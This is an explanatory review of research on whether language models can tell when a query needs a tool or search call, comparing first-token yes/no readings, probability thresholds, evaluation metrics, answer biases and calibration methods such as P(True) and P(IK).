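# Whether a language model can tell that it needs a tool or a search, and how well its yes-token probabilities show it

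## The choice between answering and calling a tool

A large language model is a program that produces text. Many such models can also send requests to other programs, such as a calculator, a search engine or a weather service. Developers call these programs tools, and they call the request a tool call or function call. A model with access to tools can answer a query from what it learned in training, or it can call a tool first. Researchers disagree about how best to predict whether a query requires a tool, and about how well the model's own outputs and internal numbers indicate this.

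Queries range from those a model can answer from memory to those it can't answer without a tool. A model can recall the year humans landed on the Moon, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses that question as its example of a needless search. No model can give today's weather in Paris from training alone, because the answer did not exist when training ended. The Paris query is a standard example in OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*.

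Most queries fall somewhere between, and a wrong choice in either direction does harm. Over-calling, which means calling a tool that the query did not need, wastes time and money. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, list delays and errors from faulty tools among the harms. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, let OpenAI's GPT-5.5 choose when to search the web while it described 500 people, places and things, and report search fees of $0.94 and $5.80 for the whole task. The model searched on 32% of the queries and scored 0.85, the same as it scored without search.

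Search results can also worsen a good answer. When Wu and colleagues forced GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to search every time, 48 of the 150 answers that had been highly accurate without search got worse, while 154 of the 350 weaker answers improved.

Under-calling, which means answering without a tool that the query needed, risks an invented answer. The harm is sometimes mild. A model with no weather tool would normally reply that it cannot give real-time information, according to *Function Calling*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A model is less likely to give such a disclaimer when asked for an obscure date or a long multiplication, and a wrong figure reads as fluently as a right one. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often make no call on queries that they get right in fewer than a fifth of attempts without tools. Qwen3-8B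 also averages 2.2 calls on queries that it gets right without tools more than nine times in ten.

Models differ in whether they more often make unneeded calls or miss needed ones. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems and a calculator. Qwen3-8B made 1,526 unneeded calls and missed 140 needed ones, while Llama-3.2-3B made 600 unneeded calls and missed 1,559 needed ones. A prompt that discouraged calls might help the Qwen model but would probably make the Llama model worse.

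### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special markers from a fixed vocabulary. All such models, including those trained for chat, only continue a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. The model estimates the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it, which *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) writes as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎).

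A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each of its layers revises that vector using the earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80, so even a short query yields thousands of hidden states.

From the last layer's hidden state at the final position, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

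P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three tokens were possible, "Yes", "No" and "The", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three logits would change nothing, because only the differences between logits count.

The system then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how likely the system is to pick a less probable token. The system appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the computation. The model therefore computes the hidden states of the query and the probabilities for the first token of the reply before it writes anything.

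### The anatomy of a tool call

A language model cannot run a calculator or open a web page. The surrounding software does that, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this software the harness. OpenAI's guide describes the exchange in five steps:

1. The application sends the model a query together with a list of available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
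3. The application runs the tool with the inputs given in the call.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its final answer, or makes further calls.

Each entry in the tool list gives a name, a description and the inputs the tool accepts. The list goes into the prompt as text, and OpenAI bills it as input tokens, so tools cost a little even when the model never calls them.

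The call is also text. In Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a model asked for the current temperature in Paris writes a special opening marker, then `{"arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}, "name": "get_current_temperature"}`, then a closing marker. Formats differ between model families. The London example in Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* uses different markers and puts the tool's name before its inputs. Because the model generates the call token by token, it can make mistakes, and Qwen warns developers to expect some calls that software cannot parse.

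Because a call opens with a marker, the choice to call can come down to one token. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, where the reply starts with the marker if and only if the model calls a tool. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" against "discuss", and kept the pairs in which changing the verb changed whether the model called a tool. The marker's average logit was 32.28 with verbs like "write" and 25.11 with verbs like "discuss". If the other logits stayed the same, that gap would multiply the odds of a call by about 1,300. The marker's average probability was 0.85 on neutrally worded requests and 0.004 on requests to discuss or analyse, with the same tasks and the same tool available.

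With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 writes its thinking before calling a tool. The first token therefore doesn't show whether it will call one, and a researcher has to look at the point where the thinking ends.

### Asking about need and observing a call

Papers on this subject measure two different events, often under the same name. In one, the researcher puts a separate question to the model, "do you need a tool for this?", and records the yes or no. In the other, the researcher gives the model the task and the tools and records whether it starts a call. The prompts differ, and so do the tokens that compete for first place. After the question, "Yes" competes with "No". During the task, the call marker competes with every token that could open an ordinary answer. Cheng and colleagues accordingly define the probability of a call as

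P(call) = p(marker) / (p(marker) + p(best other token))

Under greedy decoding, a value above 0.5 means that the marker has beaten every rival and the call goes ahead.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether asking a model if it needs a tool changes what it does next. They had each model answer yes or no to whether it was necessary to invoke an external tool, then told it to answer the original request. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's yes or no disagreed with its next step on only 2% of problems, but on 49% of problems it made a different choice than it had made without being asked the question. Across four models and two datasets, the question changed between 18% and 49% of the choices.

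The effect is clearest in Llama-3.1-8B. Cheng and colleagues gave it a search tool and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without first being asked whether it needed to search, the model searched on 220 questions. When asked first, it answered "no" all 817 times and never searched. This is probably because its answer becomes part of the text it continues, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Agreement between the answer and what the model does next is therefore weak evidence that it would have done the same unasked. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the question in one run, without mentioning tools, and recording tool calls in another.

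### Measuring the decision on eight queries

Either event gives a yes or no, and often a score, which researchers compare with a label for whether the query needed a tool. They disagree about how to assign that label. Here, "needed" means that the model fails without the tool. The labels and scores below are invented.

| Query | Tool needed? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Today's weather in Paris | Yes | 0.95 |
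| The square of a 22-digit number | Yes | 0.90 |
| The weekday of 1 January 2000 | No | 0.85 |
| The founding year of a village choir | Yes | 0.80 |
| 34 × 75 | No | 0.70 |
| The year of the Moon landing | No | 0.60 |
| The capital of France | No | 0.40 |
| 12 + 7 | No | 0.30 |

If the system calls a tool whenever the score exceeds a threshold of 0.5, it makes six calls, three needed (true positives, TP) and three unneeded (false positives, FP). It makes no call for two queries that don't need a tool (true negatives, TN). No query that needs a tool goes without a call, so there are no false negatives (FN).

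Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, 5 out of 8. A system that never called anything would also score 5 out of 8, so accuracy alone can make a useless rule look good when one class is larger than the other. Precision is the share of calls that were needed, 3 out of 6, and low precision means over-calling. Recall is the share of needed calls that the system made, 3 out of 3, and low recall means under-calling. A threshold of 0.87 would raise precision to 2 out of 2, but it would lower recall to 2 out of 3 because the system would no longer look up the choir.

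The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) puts all four counts into one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, it is 0.45 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.77 at a threshold of 0.75. Cheng and colleagues count 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate to good and 0.5 or higher as good to strong, so a system can be rated moderate to good even when half of its calls are unnecessary. The MCC is undefined for a system that never calls a tool, because the formula divides by zero, so Cheng and colleagues have no MCC for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave 817 identical answers.

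Unlike all these measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen query that needs a tool scores higher than a randomly chosen query that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table has 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one query that needs a tool and one that does not, and 14 are in the right order. The exception is the choir query, which scores below the weekday query. The AUROC is therefore 14/15, or about 0.93.

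Scores are well calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the queries that score 0.7 need a tool. The scores in the table average 0.69, but only 3 of the 8 queries (0.38) need one. The scores therefore rank the queries well but greatly overstate how often a tool is needed. Cubing every score would lower the average to 0.42 without changing the order or the AUROC, and a threshold of 0.5 would then split these queries as 0.75 did before.

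Whether poor calibration matters depends on how the system uses the score. Wu and colleagues study a system that can make a fixed number of calls and uses them on the highest-ranked queries, so the scores only need to rank the queries well. Weighing the cost of a call against the cost of a wrong answer also requires accurate probabilities. If a call costs one cent, a wrong answer costs two, and the tool always corrects the answer, a call is worth making whenever the probability of need exceeds 0.5. By this rule, the scores in the table, if treated as probabilities, would justify paying for a search on the Moon landing.

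### Five readings and four disputes

Researchers read the decision in five ways:

- Ask the model whether it needs a tool, and take the first token of its reply as the answer.
- Compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at that first token, and call the tool when the share of "yes" passes a tuned threshold.
- Let the model draft an answer, and call the tool when the draft looks uncertain.
- Train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the need for a tool in the model's hidden states.
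- Train the model itself to call tools only when it needs them.

Researchers can inspect a model's token probabilities and hidden states only if its developer makes them available, so most direct tests have used open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. Li and colleagues could not get token probabilities or hidden states from OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo.

Advocates of these methods disagree about whether the need for a tool depends on the query alone or also on the model answering it, and about which signal performs best on the same questions. They also disagree about how much a signal improves when the prompt includes reasons for using tools and worked examples, and about whether a model calls a tool after answering that it needs one.

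## Taking the model's first token as its decision

The simplest way to get a model's decision is to ask it whether it needs a tool and act on the first token of its reply. Li and colleagues call this the naive method and use it as a baseline for their own method. They tell the model to be aware of its limitations, give it the user's query, and ask it to answer "Yes" if external tools are necessary and "No" otherwise, followed by a very brief explanation.

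The method takes little computation. The model reads the prompt and writes one token, and the system can stop it before it writes the explanation. The method requires no labeled queries, trained classifier or chosen threshold. It also works with models that give users only text, so Li and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4-turbo as well as to open models. They read the first token rather than the whole reply because replies vary in length and content, which makes an overall score hard to define. In their experiments, the first token was always "Yes" or "No".

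A single token does not show how close the choice was. A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.51 and "No" 0.49 for one query, but give "Yes" 0.99 for another. Greedy decoding returns "Yes" both times. With sampling, the first query would get a "No" almost half the time, so the system might search for it on one day and not on the next. With only the token, the developer also has no threshold to raise if searches become more expensive, and so can't keep the clearest cases and drop the doubtful ones.

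### Five wordings of the same question

Li and colleagues tested how much the wording of the question matters. Four prompts varied the order of the two answers and whether they asked for an explanation after the answer. A fifth told the model to think step by step and end with yes or no. Each cell below gives accuracy, then recall, which is the share of needed calls that the model said yes to.

| Wording | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
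|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes or No", then explanation | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.87 | 0.74 / 0.89 |
| "Yes or No" only | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.92 |
| "No or Yes", then explanation | 0.52 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.88 |
| "No or Yes" only | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.82 |
| Step by step, then answer | 0.62 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.91 | no result |

Mistral-7B has no step-by-step result because it opened with yes or no even when prompted to reason first. A fourth model, the older Llama-2-7B, answered yes to nearly everything. Its recall was 0.99 or 1.00 with every wording, and its accuracy was 0.51 or 0.52. About half of the queries needed a tool, so always answering yes would have been about as accurate.

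Llama-3-8B came close to always saying yes when the order was "No or Yes". Its precision and recall imply that it said yes to about 35% of the queries with the first wording and about 97% of the same queries with the third.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model calls tools too often or too rarely. Li and colleagues left Llama-3.1-8B out of their main experiments because it performed almost identically to Llama-3-8B, and with the first wording the two models' accuracies were 0.71 and 0.72. But Llama-3-8B mainly under-called, missing 43% of the needed calls and answering yes to about 13% of the queries that needed no tool. Llama-3.1-8B mainly over-called, missing 13% of the needed calls and answering yes to about 45% of the queries that needed no tool.

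Li and colleagues suggest that "Yes or No" works better because that order is more common in training data. This could explain why accuracy falls when the order changes, but not why the answers shift towards yes. Alternatively, the Llama models may favour whichever answer the prompt mentions last. Mistral-7B shows no such preference, since its recall barely changes (0.89 against 0.88) when the order changes and the explanation stays.

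When the prompt asked for "Yes or No", also asking for an explanation raised the accuracy of all three models in the table. The explanation comes after the first token, so the gain can only have come from the request, which made each model answer yes less often. Reasoning before the answer did worse. Li and colleagues read the step-by-step replies and found long arguments whose conclusions sometimes contradicted the reasoning.

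The table is useful only for comparing wordings, since Llama-3-8B scores 58% or 62% with the first wording in the paper's main experiments, depending on what else the prompt contains. The precision that Li and colleagues report for Mistral-7B with "No or Yes" only, and for Llama-3.1-8B with step-by-step reasoning, is also doubtful because it is inconsistent with the accuracy and recall beside it.

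### Leans towards yes or no

The same model can favor yes in one test and no in another. Llama-3.1-8B said yes to at least about two thirds of the queries with every wording Li and colleagues tried, but it answered "no" to all 817 TruthfulQA questions when Cheng and colleagues asked whether it needed a tool. Cheng and colleagues count a search as needed if the model fails at least once in ten attempts without it, and by that standard 228 of the questions needed one. The model's answers therefore had a recall of zero, though their accuracy was 0.72, the same as Llama-3-8B's best result in the table. A developer who corrected for the bias measured in one test could make the model's answers worse in the other.

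Researchers have studied these biases more closely on other subjects. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void", and then in yes/no form, such as "Is this clause valid?". In English, all five models gave the negative answer more often in yes/no form. GPT-4o's negative answers rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. In German and Polish, Braun found no consistent pattern.

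A tendency to reject the statement in the question explains the counts better than Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" itself, whatever it means. Braun draws that conclusion because "no" was also frequent when the question became "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". In that question, "no" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o said "no" only 1,476 times, but it chose the equivalent option 2,129 times when the options had names. It so leaned towards rejecting the statement that the clause is valid, even when that meant saying "yes". The other four models show the same pattern.

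An experiment on sentiment also suggests that the word "no" is not the main cause. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged 39.9% of items positive when they answered on a continuous scale, 24.6% when they had to choose between two letters, and 23.2% when they had to answer yes or no. Forcing a choice between two answers caused most of the drop.

Newer models also have biases, which differ from model to model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed the action, listed the two answer options in both orders, and repeated the test with neutral letters in place of yes and no. This separates the effects of the answer word, its position in the prompt, and the verdict it expresses,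 which a single yes/no question mixes together.

Huang measures how strongly each factor pulls a model's answer, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the answer printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no pull towards either word, but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it. Swapping the order of "Yes" and "No" would not reveal this preference for the affirmative. In the yes/no test, both Gemini models favoured the answer printed first, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the one printed last.

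The leans mattered most on dilemmas where a model had no firm view. When it had a firm view, it gave the same verdict however Huang phrased the question. If tool need works the same way, a model asked whether it needs a tool to find today's weather will say "Yes" with almost any wording. For an obscure founding date, which the model may or may not know, its answer could change each time the developer edits the prompt.

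### Replies that do not open with yes or no

The method assumes that the reply starts with its answer, but chat models often start with a pleasantry such as "Sure", and sometimes with a refusal. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.35 and "No" 0.25, the first token is "Sure" and the system has no decision to act on, even though "Yes" is more probable than "No".

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's most probable first token is an answer letter. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, this was true for only 9.5% of questions with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 85.9% with Qwen-2-7B. Even a valid letter can mislead, because "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C". Similarly, a yes/no system would read a reply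 that began "No problem, let me look that up" as a no.

To fix this, Cappelletti and colleagues write the start of the model's reply themselves, a technique called prefilling. With the opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", Llama-3.1-8B produced a valid letter on 99.3% of questions. Phi-4-14B improved only from 10.7% to 41.2%. Prefilling also requires an interface that lets the developer begin the model's reply, so the method no longer works everywhere.

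A model often favors one of the possible answers but gives a higher probability to a first token that isn't an answer. Without prefilling, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was the correct letter on only 6.4% of MMLU questions. When Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the answer letters, the most probable letter was correct on 63.1%.

A plain yes/no question causes much less trouble, at least when the prompt requires a short reply. Braun's prompts ended with an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No", and 99.4% of about 153,000 replies from models including Llama-3.1-8B contained nothing else. The wording of the request therefore matters more here than any fixed tendency of the model.

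### When the first token and the text disagree

Two 2024 studies found that a model's first token and its finished text could give different answers. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. They recorded the most probable answer letter for the first token, let the model finish its reply, and used a trained classifier to identify the answer in the text. The two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B. For Llama-2-70B, the figure was 13.3%.

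Refusals caused much of the disagreement. Llama-2-7B declined to answer up to 51.4% of the survey questions, but its first-token probabilities still ranked the answer letters. On MMLU, the first token disagreed with the text 51.4% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 13.2% of the time for Llama-2-70B. Llama-2-7B scored 41.0% when Wang and colleagues graded its text and 34.9% when they graded its first token. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement in five of the six, but did not eliminate it.

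Some of the trouble came from where the answer appeared in the reply. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2 models opened every reply with a space token, and that Gemma-7B usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving its letter. Reading the second or third token instead made the answers only slightly more stable when the researchers added typos or shuffled the options. Under these changes, the text answers were more stable than the first-token answers in Gemma-7B and both Llama-2 models tested. They were about equally stable in Mistral-7B, where the first token and the text agreed on about 90% of questions.

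These figures come from multiple-choice questions given to models from 2023 and early 2024. Li and colleagues report that when models answered whether they needed a tool, their explanations did not contradict the yes or no that came before. This supports treating the first token as the model's decision, but it is little evidence that the decision was right, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

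### Near-certain opening tokens

Some recent models put nearly all their probability on one opening token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) measured this on solutions to school maths problems, where the opener is usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". The most likely opener had an average probability of 0.995 for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B and 0.974 for Qwen3.6-27B.

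This near-certainty was almost unrelated to success. When Kim and No forced the Gemma model to begin with its 20th most probable token, it solved 96.63% of the problems, against 96.66% with its most probable token. The version of Gemma4-31B without instruction tuning spread its probability more widely, and its success rate fell from 70% to 55% when it was forced to begin with the 20th token. Later training can thus make the first token a fixed feature of the model's style.

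The finding concerns maths solutions, where an opener such as "Let" barely limits what the model writes next. Unlike such openers, "Yes" and "No" lead to different actions, so training may shape their probabilities differently. But the result shows that a model can give its first token a probability near 1 for reasons unrelated to whether its answer will be correct. Drawing several first tokens and taking a vote would not help then, because nearly all of them would be the same.

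### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write their thinking before any yes or no. One way to get the answer immediately is to insert an empty thinking block and read the next token. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus to predict from one token what type of reply would follow. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used the same method to ask Qwen3-8B yes/no questions. The decision still takes one token, but the model makes it without its usual reasoning.

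How much this matters depends on whether the model decides before or during its thinking. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether each model would call a tool. The probes' predictions just before the first reasoning token matched those at the end of the thinking more than 80% of the time, so for most queries an early reading would give the same decision.

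The remaining cases may include many of the mistakes that a developer wants to catch. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) tried to detect unneeded calls from the internal activity of Qwen3-4B. Average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, was 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the thinking. Missed calls were easier to detect early, with scores between 0.81 and 0.93 before any thinking across the Qwen3 models tested. Both studies used internal activity rather than a stated yes or no, so they are only indirect evidence about the first-token method. They suggest that an empty thinking block would make unneeded calls harder to detect, more so than missed calls.

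The alternative is to let the model reason first, then read the first token of its answer. The decision may then take hundreds of tokens, which removes the method's main advantage, and the biases do not always disappear. In Huang's test, reasoning removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combined bias towards "no" and the last answer, but GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell only from 0.42 to 0.22. A model may also skip the reasoning it was asked for. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls.

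Wu and colleagues asked seven models, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.5, whether they needed outside help, and compared the replies with how well each model did without tools. The need the models stated often differed from their actual need. If a model is wrong about what it can do without tools, reading its reply more accurately won't correct the error.

Reading the decision from a full reply can remove errors that come from the answer format. Huang let models state their decisions in free text and had a second model record what each had chosen. Two of these recording models, from different model families, agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. To make a tool decision this way, a system would have to generate a full reply and run a second model before it began to answer the query.

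## Comparing the probabilities of yes and no with a threshold

A system can ask the same yes/no question but use the probabilities of both answers instead of only the winning word. Li and colleagues combine the two into a yes-score:

yes-score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", both measured at the first token of the reply. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the system calls the tool when it exceeds a threshold l, which the developer usually chooses using labelled queries. The score can be computed even when the most likely first token is neither word. For example, if "Sure" has a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.35 and "No" 0.25, the score is 0.35 / 0.60, or about 0.58.

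### What a threshold can change

The softmax function gives P(Yes) = exp(z_Y) / S and P(No) = exp(z_N) / S, where z_Y and z_N are the logits of the two words and S is the sum over the whole vocabulary. S cancels when these go into the formula. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_Y) then gives

yes-score = exp(z_Y) / (exp(z_Y) + exp(z_N)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_Y − z_N)))

The last expression is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The yes-score therefore depends only on the difference d = z_Y − z_N. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12.

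Because the logistic function always rises with d, the score exceeds l exactly when

d > ln(l / (1 − l))

The right-hand side is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about 1.73 for a threshold of 0.85. Tuning the threshold only raises or lowers this cutoff. When "Yes" or "No" is the most likely token, greedy decoding picks "Yes" if d is above 0, so the first-token method is then equivalent to setting l = 0.5.

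Changing the threshold can correct a bias towards yes or no. If the wording of the prompt adds 1.73 to d for every query, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 cancels the effect. Such a bias changes the first token only when d is close to zero. For example, adding 1.73 changes the token from "No" to "Yes" when d is −1, but not when it is −5. This may be why, in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, bias mattered most on dilemmas where a model did not clearly favour either answer.

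Changing the threshold doesn't change how the queries rank, so the AUROC stays the same. If a model gives a higher score to a question about the capital of France than to one about the founding year of a village choir, every threshold that triggers a search for the choir also triggers one for the capital. A single threshold also can't correct a bias that differs between kinds of query, such as a stronger lean towards yes on long queries. The developer would need a separate threshold for each kind. Li and colleagues fitted new thresholds for queries that came with one or more named tools, because those queries differed too much from the plain ones.

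### Eight queries from a model that leans towards yes

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 to four queries that need a tool, and 0.93, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 to four that don't. Every score exceeds 0.5, so the first token is "Yes" for all eight queries and is correct for four of them.

| Threshold | Calls made | Needed calls made | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
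| 0.85 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.94 | 3 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.96 | 2 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

No threshold classifies all eight queries correctly, because a query that doesn't need a call scores 0.93, above one that does at 0.90. Thresholds of 0.85 and 0.94 each classify seven correctly. The error at 0.85 is an unneeded call, and the error at 0.94 is a missed call, so the better threshold depends on which error is worse.

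Li and colleagues treat scores near 0.5 as a sign that the model is uncertain. This is reasonable for a model that favors neither answer, but it would be misleading here because the doubtful queries are those around 0.9, where needed and unneeded queries mix, and the query at 0.60 is the clearest "no" of the eight.

### Computing the score

A model's vocabulary often contains several tokens for the same answer, such as "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space. Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.20, "No" 0.35 and "no" 0.05. Counting only the capitalised tokens gives yes a score of 0.30 / 0.65, or 0.46, while adding up the variants of each word gives 0.50 / 0.90, or 0.56. At a threshold of 0.5, the two scores lead to different decisions.

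The developer should add the probabilities, not the logits. The derivation above still holds if ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …) replaces each word's logit. The score can then give a different answer from the first token, even at a threshold of 0.5. In this example, the most likely single token is "No".

The developer should also check how much probability falls on tokens other than "Yes" and "No". If P(Yes) is 0.03 and P(No) is 0.01, the score is 0.75, the same as if the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25. But in the first case, 96% of the probability is on other tokens, perhaps "Sure", the start of a refusal or the marker that opens a block of reasoning. Recording P(Yes) + P(No) with each score shows when this happens, and a clearer instruction or a prefilled opening may fix it.

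Comparing the probabilities of yes and no can still be informative when their total is small, as Cappelletti and colleagues found with answer letters. A developer can check this by measuring accuracy separately for low-total scores.

### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, the developer scores labelled queries, tries a range of thresholds, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy or lowest cost. The developer then tests it on a separate set of queries, because a threshold can fit chance patterns in a small sample. In the example above, any threshold between 0.80 and 0.90 makes the same eight decisions, so these queries give no reason to prefer 0.81 to 0.89, but the choice will matter for any new queries that may score between the two.

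Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) followed a careful version of this procedure in *Know Before You Fetch*. Their score is the probability that a model gives to its own draft answer, but the same steps apply to a yes-score. They split about 2,000 questions into five parts, used four parts to choose among 41 candidate thresholds, and measured accuracy on the fifth. They did this with each part as the test set, and repeated the whole process with twenty different splits. To estimate error margins, they resampled the questions 200 times and chose the thresholds again each time, so the margins include the chance variation in which threshold is chosen.

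Dong and colleagues also tested whether better calibration would improve the decisions. They adjusted the scores to match observed accuracy without changing their order, then tuned the threshold again, and none of the decisions changed.

A tuned threshold also depends on the definition of need used in the labels. If the labels mark queries that usually require a tool, the threshold will reflect that standard, even for a model that can answer some of those queries without one.

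Li and colleagues tested whether thresholds work on new kinds of query. They fitted thresholds on Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 user queries, and applied them unchanged to two tasks from their own benchmark, one of which used conversations with several turns. They used two models, each with a long and a short prompt, which gave eight comparisons. The thresholds did better than the first token in five and equally well in three. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on tool decisions, the thresholds did better in four, equally well in two and worse in two.

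Li and colleagues suggest that the right threshold depends more on the model than on the benchmark. It also depends on the prompt, because Llama-3-8B's share of yes answers changed so much with the wording that a threshold fitted to one wording could work badly for another. On Metatool, tuned thresholds did 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points better than using the first token before fine-tuning.

### The case for trusting a model's probabilities

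The best-known evidence that a model's probabilities reflect what it knows comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, studied four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

The researchers' argument starts from multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave the options closely matched how often those options were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Models were also well calibrated when shown one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. The researchers reasoned that a model that can do this might also be able to judge its own answers, and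 that a model with calibrated replies to "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about what it knows.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. The 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and even 20 worked examples did not fix this. Saying that a tool is needed resembles choosing "none of the above", since both reject the available answers. Good calibration between concrete options may therefore not extend to judging whether a tool is needed.

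#### P(True)

P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own proposed answer being correct. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then shows the question and that answer, and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

Like the yes-score, P(True) compares two possible replies at one position, but it evaluates an answer rather than a query. A system could call a tool when P(True) is low, but the model would first have to write a draft answer and read it again.

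Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the examples mostly corrected the scale of the scores. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped on short-answer tasks, but less on code and maths solutions. With the largest model, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than its answers overall.

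#### P(IK)

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Estimating this is much closer to deciding whether to call a tool. Kadavath and colleagues considered training the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments. Instead, they added a value head, an extra output that turns the model's last hidden state into a single score.

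The researchers drew 30 answers to each question to build the training data. If 20 were correct, the data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then trained the head and the whole model on this data.

P(IK) is therefore a trained predictor, not the raw probability of "Yes" or any other word. Its success shows that a model can learn to predict which questions it will get right, but not that the probability of "Yes" carries this information without that training, although the paper's title can suggest that it does.

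The AUROC values below are for the largest model. The first column comes from training on trivia questions only, and the second from training on all the listed tasks except school maths.

| Task | Trivia only | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.752 |

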